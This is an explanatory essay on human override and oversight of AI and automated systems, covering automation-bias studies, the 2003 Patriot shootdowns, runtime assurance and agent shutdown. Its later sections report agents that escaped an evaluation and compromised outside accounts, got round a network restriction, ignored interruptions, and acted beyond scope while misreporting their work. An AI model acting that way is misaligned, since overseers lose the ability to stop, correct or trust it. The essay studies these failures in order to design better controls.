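Reviewing a system's output works when the reviewer has independent access to the truth, has time to use it, and can check the work with less effort than doing it. A ministry that asks a language model to summarise 400 reports may fail the last condition, because only someone who has read the reports can say what the summary left out. Agents make review harder because an error can be in a part of the work that nobody thinks to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that output review alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that people must supervise agents while they run. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, describes a login check that an agent from the software company Lovable wrote with its logic reversed, so that it blocked authorised users and admitted unauthorised ones. The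 publishing process did not catch the mistake, and more than 170 applications shipped with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

Error statistics give people a different kind of reason to doubt a system's output. Suppose that 2% of benefit claims are fraudulent, and that a scoring tool flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it flags 180 fraudulent and 490 honest ones, so about 73% of its flags are wrong. A caseworker who knows this has very good reason to doubt every flag but cannot tell which 490 are wrong. Her agency can still use the figure, for instance by ruling that nobody loses a payment because of a flag alone. Error statistics are much more useful for decisions about a whole tool, or a whole class of its outputs, than for decisions about a single output.

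An automatic trigger can act without the operator understanding the system, but the engineer who sets the trigger's limit must understand it. The trigger catches only what that engineer chose to measure. For example, a runtime monitor that tracks how often the imagery tool flags a picture would miss the wrongly flagged haystack, because one wrong box among thousands barely changes the rate.

### Errors that show at once and errors that show months later

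A procurement lawyer asks a search tool for every contract that contains a particular termination clause. The tool returns twelve documents. She opens all twelve and finds that two are irrelevant. Ignoring those two is all the override she needs, and the tool's opacity has delayed her by a minute. The argument from opacity is weakest in this case, but even here she would not notice if the tool had missed a relevant contract.

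The benefit-fraud score is much harder to override well. The caseworker sees a number and a file. If she suspends an honest claimant's payments, the mistake may come to light only when the claimant wins an appeal months later, and she may never hear the result. If the claimant doesn't appeal, the error leaves no trace. She can therefore use the tool for years without learning when to distrust it. Opacity does real harm here, because a visible rule ("flagged for two addresses in one year") would at least let her ask whether the claimant had moved house.

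The agency can check and reverse the model's decisions without following its reasoning. It can have investigators examine a random sample of claims, flagged and unflagged, without showing them the score. It can require independent evidence, such as an employer's payroll record, before anyone stops a payment. Some wrong decisions will still get through, so the most important part of the override is reversing them by finding the people affected and paying them back.

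### The Patriot shootdowns

An interceptor takes effect before anyone checks the system's classification of the target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that one aircraft had been classified as an attacking anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as an attacking ballistic missile.

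The Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide as the Tornado approached, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). The crew had limited information. MIT Technology Review described a control station that displayed the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty identification transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence, in line with existing procedures and rules of engagement.

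The Defense Science Board found problems beyond the transponder. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Communication links were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The Patriot's operating protocol was also largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles over 30 days while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, which the Board put at 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy one. With about 60 batteries in the field, it estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to cause a shootdown somewhere.

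The Patriot errors of 2003 are strong evidence that a human in the firing sequence may not stop a wrong engagement, but weaker evidence about opaque reasoning. The system ran on rules written by engineers, not on a neural network, and those rules were opaque only to the crew, who had no time to inspect them. Even a perfectly readable classifier would have been little help to someone with a minute to read it. A neural network would also have made it harder for investigators to establish afterwards why the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile.

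The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. More control helps only if operators also have more grounds to doubt the system, so the Board's calls for better identification and better links between air-defence systems matter at least as much. It also proposed safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. A rule against firing into a corridor protects a pilot even if the classifier is wrong and nobody in the battery realises it. These measures all move the useful part of the override earlier, to when a commander decides where the battery may fire and how much of the sequence to automate. However, the same Patriots succeeded against at least eight of the nine ballistic missiles, and a slower protocol might have let some through.

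### Do people doubt the machine when they should?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Its opposite is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

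Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's, using features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was correct.

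The predicted chance of switching to the AI's view rose from 20% for people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. The measure of background combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. A little knowledge seems to make people readier to defer. But people switched on good advice as well as bad, so the curve describes reliance in general and not error. The participants were also barely better than chance at the task themselves, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing between two options would give 2.5. Those who got every practice round right switched to the AI's answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. That fits the second step of the argument from opacity quite well, since people who can do the task themselves have their own grounds for doubt.

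Soldiers might behave differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. On the easier aircraft, where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the AI's advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1% of trials), although that measure does not distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

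Military education may help, as the study suggests, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. The civilians also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools had become far more common. The study left out errors of omission, which are probably the worse danger with the imagery tool.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the study described the adviser as extensively trained and tested (8.5%) as when it described the adviser as still undergoing testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In real work it would be, provided the description was true. In the experiment, however, chance decided whether the advice was right, so the description influenced the cadets even though it was unrelated to the advice's accuracy. A ministry that passes a supplier's test claims on to its operators will change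 how often they override the tool, so it should check those claims first.

### Do explanations help?

If opacity leaves people without grounds to doubt a system's answer, an explanation should supply them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Some judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people, so each could correct the other's mistakes. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument.

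On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score were 89% accurate, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Adding an explanation gave 88%, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with showing only the answer and confidence score. When the AI was wrong, explaining its preferred answer lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and the law questions. It raised accuracy by about 5% on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there and had learned to rely on it less.

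These results support the view that error statistics can guide reliance, since a confidence score is a statistic about a single case. But the conditions were favourable, because participants learned after every sentiment review whether they had been right. A caseworker using a fraud score doesn't get that feedback. Bansal and colleagues also re-examined earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help. In nearly all of them, the AI alone would have outperformed the human and AI together. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0% and the two together 74.6%. The people in that study overrode the AI too often, or in the wrong places.

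Language models produce more fluent explanations, which might be better or worse. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, most of which the participants could not solve themselves. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong. The five groups of 25 people differed in what they saw with each answer.

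| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures don't support this. People who saw the full text accepted many more correct answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The one-sided argument fits the conclusion better, and participants also rated it the most helpful explanation. Arguments on both sides did best at helping people spot wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and a 7-point difference is about one standard error. The idea is promising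 but needs a larger trial. Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar, explaining the second-best answer as well as the best, and found no significant gain.

The studies give a buyer no reason to count an explanation feature as part of the override. The explanation may not reflect what produced the output, and even if it does, people may be no better at rejecting the output when it's wrong. A buyer can test this for its own tool by giving staff cases with known errors, half with explanations and half without, and comparing how many errors they catch in each half.

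### Overseeing an agent's work

People reviewing an agent's finished work often have all the information they need to find its faults. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they use it. Each of 36 Python programmers used a coding agent to do six small tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

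Participants readily dealt with the visible failures but resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They could read the code and the requirements and run their own tests, so the system's hidden reasoning did not stop them from finding the defects. They mostly didn't look for reasons to doubt the system. This counts against the argument from opacity, because it suggests that reading the system's reasoning would not have made its overseers much more vigilant.

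Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Those who caught the defect also spent a larger share of the task not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. An agency that judges its reviewers by clicks and keystrokes would therefore be measuring the wrong thing. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found a related pattern, in which people who resisted planted misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying the model's response.

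The success rate on silent defects rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after participants had seen their first results, though practice may explain part of the rise. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but vigilance seems to fade quickly, and an agency could maintain it by planting known faults in routine work and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

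Experts doing real work catch some errors that machines miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a scientist working with several AI agents through three experiments. The scientist detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents introduced. Agents often found errors by reading code and logs, while the scientist checked whether results made physical sense, which requires knowing physics but not how the agents reasoned. Such checks are useful, but no one should plan on a human reviewer catching most of an agent's errors.

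Human override assumes that the agent waits for people to intervene. In the incidents that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* collected, the chance to intervene passed before anyone took it, and some agents continued after their users tried to interrupt them.

### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Many governments respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that these policies do harm because people cannot reliably perform the oversight, yet the requirement reassures everyone that the public is protected. An agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm that might never have been approved without a human override, and avoid accountability for the damage.

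The experiments partly support the first half of this. People catch some errors, but too few to make up for a bad tool. Green's argument is strongest for faults that no single case reveals. If a fraud score treats one group of claimants more harshly than another, a caseworker could carefully review a thousand files without finding the problem, because each file may look ordinary on its own.

The best reply to Green is that his argument counts against using oversight as a reason to approve a tool, but not against having an override. Removing the caseworker's power to reject a flag would not make the score any fairer, and it would let through the errors she does catch. An agency could also test its oversight before adopting the tool by planting wrong scores among real files, measuring how many its own caseworkers reject under normal workloads, and publishing the result. If they reject 30%,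 the agency must justify the tool on the assumption that 70% of such errors will reach the public. It would need a separate test for unfairness across the whole caseload. Green's criticism still applies in full to a policy that names a human reviewer without evidence of what that reviewer can detect.

### Tracking and tracing

A working override does not by itself give people control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for such control, and neither mentions an override switch. They adapted their account from philosophical work on free will and moral responsibility, and wanted to avoid a "responsibility gap", in which an autonomous system does harm and no human is properly responsible.

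The tracking condition requires a system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that the outcome can always be traced to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

The Patriot missile system shows that having a person at the controls does not guarantee tracking, where the system responds to its commanders' reasons and the relevant facts, or tracing, where responsibility for its actions can be traced to people. Its commanders had an overwhelming reason not to shoot at friendly aircraft, and the most relevant fact was that nearly everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly. The protocol was designed for heavy missile attack and did not respond well enough to that reason or that fact, so tracking failed even though a crew could decline to fire. Tracing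 is less clear. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed its procedures and training, which suggests that responsibility lies with the people who chose a largely automatic protocol and kept it for a war it did not suit.

An opaque system can in principle satisfy the tracking condition, because the condition concerns what the system responds to, not whether anyone can follow how it does so. Whether a particular system satisfies it is difficult to verify. Testers have to change one fact at a time and check whether the output responds as it should. If they add a medical emblem to the roof of a lorry in a test picture, an imagery tool that separates military from protected vehicles should change its label. If they change only the surname on a benefit claim, the fraud score should stay the same. These tests cover only the facts that testers thought to vary, and an opaque model has no readable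 rule from which they could work out how it treats other facts. The buyer can therefore claim tracking only within a stated operating envelope and has to keep the system inside it.

Tracing closes the responsibility gap only if the person named in the agency's file knows where the system fails and can withdraw it, though that person doesn't need to follow its reasoning. Buying a system tends to split this knowledge and authority between two organisations. If only the supplier's engineers know that the imagery tool fails in snow, and only a ministry officer can stop its use in snow, then nobody has both the knowledge and the power to prevent the error, however complete the logs are.

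## How is an override designed and tested?

An override needs six parts, and if one is missing, the other five may be useless. The parts are an operating envelope, a signal that the system has left it, a person or monitor with the authority to act, a path that carries the command, a safe state for the system to enter, and a log.

In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor saw the dive from a nearby aircraft, had the authority to end it, and ordered him by radio three times to recover. The orders had no effect because they relied on the unconscious student to carry them out. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System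 (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force had added to its F-16s in 2014, then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### The six parts

The table sets the parts of Auto GCAS, as Hobbs and colleagues describe them, beside a possible design for the ministry's imagery tool.

| Part | Auto GCAS on an F-16 | The imagery tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Flight above a minimum speed, except during landing and aerial refuelling | Summer pictures of open desert, from the sensors that the supplier tested |
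| Signal | The predicted path of a recovery manoeuvre meets the terrain map, with a buffer | Flags per thousand pictures leave their usual range, or weather data show snow |
| Authority | The system acts alone, but the pilot can interrupt it, start it or turn it off | The duty supervisor, or a monitor whose limit she has approved |
| Command path | The aircraft's flight controls | A switch in the queue software, which works even if the tool has frozen |
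| Safe state | Wings level and climbing clear of the ground | Tool out of the queue, with analysts searching the pictures themselves |
| Log | Data on every automatic recovery | Times of each signal, decision and command, and a list of withdrawn flags |

A monitor can use an envelope only if it is defined in measurable terms. A program can check a picture's date, coordinates and snow cover, but not whether it shows "normal conditions". The signal the monitor uses should also come from outside the opaque component where possible, so the imagery tool's own confidence score is a poor choice.

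The requirements for Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, in which the aircraft climbs to avoid a collision that was never going to happen, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. An override can't protect anyone once its users have turned it off, so its designer has to limit false alarms as well as missed faults. The right balance depends on how much harm each does. A lift door that reopens for no reason delays passengers by a few seconds, so its designer can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the door on someone.

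### A simple controller in charge of a complex one

Auto GCAS is an example of what engineers call runtime assurance. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, from the late 1990s. It has a primary controller that does the job well but that nobody can fully verify, and a backup controller that does much less but is simple enough to verify. A monitor checks the primary controller's commands, and if they would lead to danger, a switch transfers control to the backup. The primary controller may be a neural network or, as in the F-16, a human pilot.

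The design depends on a careful definition of "safe". A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore has to keep the car inside a smaller set of states, those from which the backup can still prevent a collision. If the backup brakes at a constant rate *a*, a car moving at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At a distance *d* from the wall it is safe only if

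*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

With braking of 8 metres per second squared and 25 metres to go, the limit is 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. Several times a second, the monitor calculates what state the car would be in one step later if it followed the primary controller's proposed command. If that state satisfies the inequality, the monitor lets the command through; otherwise, it applies the brakes.

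This works because the car starts in a safe state, every command the monitor lets through leads to another safe state, and braking from a safe state does too. The car therefore never leaves the safe set. The proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller chose its command, so the guarantee holds even if the network is wrong or nobody can understand it. This is why runtime assurance suits opaque components so well.

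Hobbs and colleagues note that, with runtime assurance, verifying safety gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work when they change that controller. In *ASTM F3269*, an account of a draft aviation standard, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues add that the approach permits commercial components whose source code is unavailable. The standards body ASTM has since published the final version, which presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the pattern as separating "capability" from "authority". The learned component contributes its skill but has control only while the monitor allows it.

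The backup controller may also be opaque. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance proof that the backup controller is safe with checks during operation. In such designs, the backup proposes a complete path to safety and the monitor checks it. If a later proposal fails the check, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

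### Where runtime assurance stops working

A monitor can prevent a harm only if its designers can express that harm as a limit on quantities that trustworthy instruments measure. "Stay 30 metres from the lead aircraft" meets this condition, but "Do not mistake a school bus for a missile launcher" doesn't, because the only component that estimates what the object is may be the opaque one. A monitor can keep an armed drone out of a no-strike zone, but it can't check the drone's identification of a target inside the permitted zone. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the related criticism that most work on runtime assurance covers vehicle safety, such as avoiding collisions, but not whether a command leaves the mission achievable.

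The monitor also needs correct information. The draft standard bars its components from using data before a separate function has checked it. The Auto GCAS designers worried that a failed navigation unit could lead the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system disables itself when a supporting subsystem fails. The monitor's guarantee also assumes that the engineers' model of the vehicle is accurate. For example, the braking formula is wrong if the car's tyres are bald.

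Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. A modular system might first avoid hitting the ground and cross the boundary while doing so. That is probably the right choice over a desert but may be a very bad one next to a hostile border, so the designers need to rank the limits in advance.

For every condition in which the complex component will operate, the draft standard requires a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing for a condition, the developer must build it or forbid operation in that condition. Both must also meet the assurance level that the complex component's job would require. A ministry can check for gaps by asking any supplier to fill in a table listing the monitor and recovery function for each operating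 condition. For the imagery tool, both entries for snow would probably be blank.

### The X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight software. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, reports in *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that developers working for the agency loaded machine-learning agents into the aircraft in December 2022 and flew them over several days. Defense News (2024) reports that the aircraft made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, with two pilots in the cockpit to monitor the agents and switch between them. The last stage included mock dogfights that brought the aircraft within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16. The pilots had what AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* calls an on/off switch, and they never had to take over.

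This is a good safety record for a dangerous test, but because the pilots never needed to take over, the flights provide no evidence of how well a takeover works in an emergency. They are also limited evidence about the agents, since 21 flights without a takeover are compatible with a true rate of one takeover in every eight flights (calculated below). That calculation assumes the same agent flew every time, but Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, changing more than 100,000 lines of software over the programme.

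The retraining would have been reckless if safety had depended on the agent. The X-62A also has a "safety trip" system, and an official at the Air Force Research Laboratory said its design let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. Being able to change the agent this quickly is the practical advantage of runtime assurance. The officials in charge also made modest claims. The programme manager said the purpose was to show that the team could safely test such agents in air combat, and the officials declined to say how often the AI won.

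*AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports a flight at more than 550 miles an hour with the Secretary of the Air Force on board. In 2026 the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). A parallel set of tests, which matters more for override, covered enhanced safety rules to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking operational limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

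The Air Force has also fitted ordinary F-16s with similar equipment under a programme called VENOM. They first flew in June 2026, and first flew under an agent's control about a month later (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). An officer quoted in The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) says a pilot is always on board and can start and stop specific algorithms. Before the flights, engineers used a simulator to check that the autonomy could not exceed its limits whatever commands it received (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*). These simulator checks test an override better than an uneventful flight does, because they put the limits under strain.

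Nagarajan and colleagues call the safety pilot a "catch-all recovery function" and note that autonomous flight tests commonly rely on one. An uncrewed aircraft might use the X-62A's software, but it would have no pilots aboard, so its buyer would need evidence that whatever replaces them works.

### The timing condition

An override has to finish before the harm occurs:

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(transmit) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm).

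Suppose a drone is 12 seconds from hitting a building. Its operator takes 3 seconds to notice the danger and 5 to decide what to do, the command takes 1 second to reach the drone, and the drone takes 1 second to turn away. The total is 10 seconds, which leaves a margin of 2. If glare on the screen means the operator takes 6 seconds to notice, the total rises to 13, which is 1 second too long, and the drone hits the building even though the operator made no mistake.

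Averages can hide override failures. If detection takes 3 seconds half the time and 6 seconds the other half, the average margin of half a second looks acceptable, but the override fails in half the cases. A buyer should therefore ask for the slowest measured time, or at least a high percentile, for each of the four steps, all measured under the same conditions.

The designer can shorten a step or postpone the harm. An automatic trigger would cut the 5-second decision to almost nothing, leaving the drone 4 seconds to spare even with slow detection. A lower speed limit near buildings would leave more time for every step. But a trigger that fires early enough to be safe may fire too often. To find the balance for Auto GCAS, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not annoy pilots if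 it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. That leaves no time for a human decision, so the system starts the recovery itself and lets the pilot interrupt it.

### Software agents

Switching off the program may not stop an agent that works in files and email. The people responsible for it have to revoke its credentials, halt its copies and reverse its actions.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give the agent access to other systems. Revoking them is usually the first step, because it cuts off every copy of the agent that uses them, including copies that nobody has found. The agent needs its own credentials for this to work well. If it uses an employee's login, revoking that login locks her out too, so an administrator may hesitate. Some tokens also keep working after revocation until they expire, so a test should measure the time until other systems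 refuse the agent's requests, not just the time until the administrator clicks "revoke". Agents may also obtain access that nobody gave them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised external accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Revoking the agents' original credentials would not have ended their access through those accounts.

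An agent may also have started helper agents or scheduled jobs for later. To halt them all, the agency needs an inventory of them before an emergency. It also has to decide what to do with unfinished work, such as a database the agent has only partly moved.

The agency can reverse only some of a system's actions. It can restore a deleted file from a backup and may be able to recover a payment, but it cannot unsend a letter telling a claimant that her benefit has ended. The designer can sort actions in advance and hold the irreversible ones for approval or for a fixed delay. A one-hour hold on outgoing letters gives the agency an hour to stop a letter that would otherwise go out in a second, which may be enough to meet the timing condition.

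An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how long some of these steps can take. An agent in training that was supposed to work offline got round a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Most of the delay came after detection, so an automatic halt, or a person on duty with authority to stop the run, might have saved hours, compared with minutes for a better monitor.

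The same month, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who described a trade-off in work on safety and alignment. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, but the company found it hard to train an agent to push through obstacles while still stopping at the limits of its permission.

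Instructing an agent to stay within scope is a weak form of override because it relies on the component that may be failing. A stronger design places a simple program between the agent and everything it can affect. The program checks each request against a list of permitted addresses, spending caps and deletion limits that the agent cannot edit. The program should also produce the log, so that the record does not depend on the agent's account of its own work. This is runtime assurance applied to software, and it has the same weakness. The program can block a payment above £500, but it cannot recognise a misleading sentence in a memo the agent is allowed to write.

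### When the link is lost

A remote operator's override depends on a radio link, which terrain, a fault or an enemy can cut. If the link is lost, the system has to do what someone chose in advance, and every choice carries a risk.

The safe state depends on the machine. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a ground vehicle can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. In its study of a cargo drone, one of the examples in the draft standard, the German Aerospace Center chose to end the flight if the drone left its permitted area, so that it would never fly over a populated area. A crash is an acceptable safe state in that case because nobody is underneath.

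Every option has risks for a military drone whose link is jammed. If it flies home, it may reveal its base or approach friendly air defences that can't identify it. If it circles, it burns fuel and becomes a target. If it lands, the enemy may capture it, and if it continues the mission, nobody can call it off. An enemy who learns which response the designers chose can trigger it by jamming the link. The best response may vary between missions, so operators should be able to set it before each flight, and testers should try every setting.

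Civilian systems have a similar problem. If a benefits agency loses contact with its supplier's fraud-scoring service, it could suspend all new payments until the service returns. That would protect the budget but leave honest claimants without money for rent. Paying everyone and checking later may be the safer state, even though it lets some fraud through.

### How many tests are enough?

In a trial of an override, the tester introduces a fault, starts a clock, and checks that the system reaches its safe state before the harm would have occurred. Suppose the override fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

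(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.01 the formula gives 298.1, so a tester needs 299 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. For *p* = 0.001 it gives 2,994.2, or 2,995 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by *n*. For the X-62A's 21 flights, the exact bound is 13%. The 95% confidence level describes the test method. If the true rate were 1% or higher, 299 trials without a failure would occur at most one time in twenty.

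A tester who plans to allow for one failure would need 473 trials to support the same 1% claim. If the supplier instead repairs the fault, the count should start again from zero because the repaired override is a new one.

Testing alone also quickly becomes impractical as the safety claim gets stronger. Hobbs and colleagues cite the civil aviation standard for the worst failures, a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Supporting that claim by testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Engineers can support such a claim only by adding other evidence, such as a proof that a simple backup controller works, which is another reason to keep the backup simple.

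A buyer needs separate trials for false alarms, run in normal conditions with no fault present. The counts from both sets of trials, with the conditions for each, can become the acceptance test in a contract, alongside negative requirements that state the limits the system must never cross.

The arithmetic holds only if the trials resemble real use, and they often don't. Operators who know that a fault is coming will notice it faster than operators in the sixth hour of a quiet shift, when automation bias has had time to develop. Repeated trials by the same operator can also overstate the evidence. If 30 operators each run ten trials, and whether the override works depends mainly on the operator, then 300 trials without a failure provide little more evidence than 30, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

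A failure rate measured in testing doesn't predict how an override will perform against an enemy, because the rate is an average over the situations the tester sampled, and the enemy chooses the situation. An override that works in 99.5% of sampled cases may fail every time in the remaining 0.5%, and an enemy who finds one of those cases will use it repeatedly. The buyer can pay a skilled team to look for such cases before delivery. If the team finds none after a month, that is useful evidence, but it doesn't provide a failure rate.

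Updates also weaken test results, because nobody can tell by inspecting an opaque model which results still hold. If people detect the imagery tool's errors by eye, a new version may make different errors that are harder to spot, so the agency has to run those trials again. Results for a monitor, command path and backup can remain valid after an update if these parts don't depend on the model's output and the supplier hasn't changed them. A ministry that expects monthly updates therefore has good reason to keep as much of the override as possible outside the model.

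## What do United States defence rules require?

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires some of this engineering in American weapons. A weapon with autonomous functions must keep its engagements within set limits of time and place, pass realistic tests, and go through more tests when its software changes. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Most other military AI, including an American version of the imagery tool, falls under broader and vaguer rules, several of which changed in 2026.

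A rule's hold on a programme office depends on the kind of document that contains it. The Department cannot set aside a statute, but its leaders can change or waive a directive or instruction, which binds staff until they do. A memo can be weaker. The Department's 2021 memo on responsible AI set out six tenets, including real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes an official of Congress's audit agency as saying the Department had signalled that staff should follow the tenets but had not made them an instruction.

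### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator sends it at four tanks she has seen on a screen, but autonomous if she sends it into a valley to find any tank of a given model.

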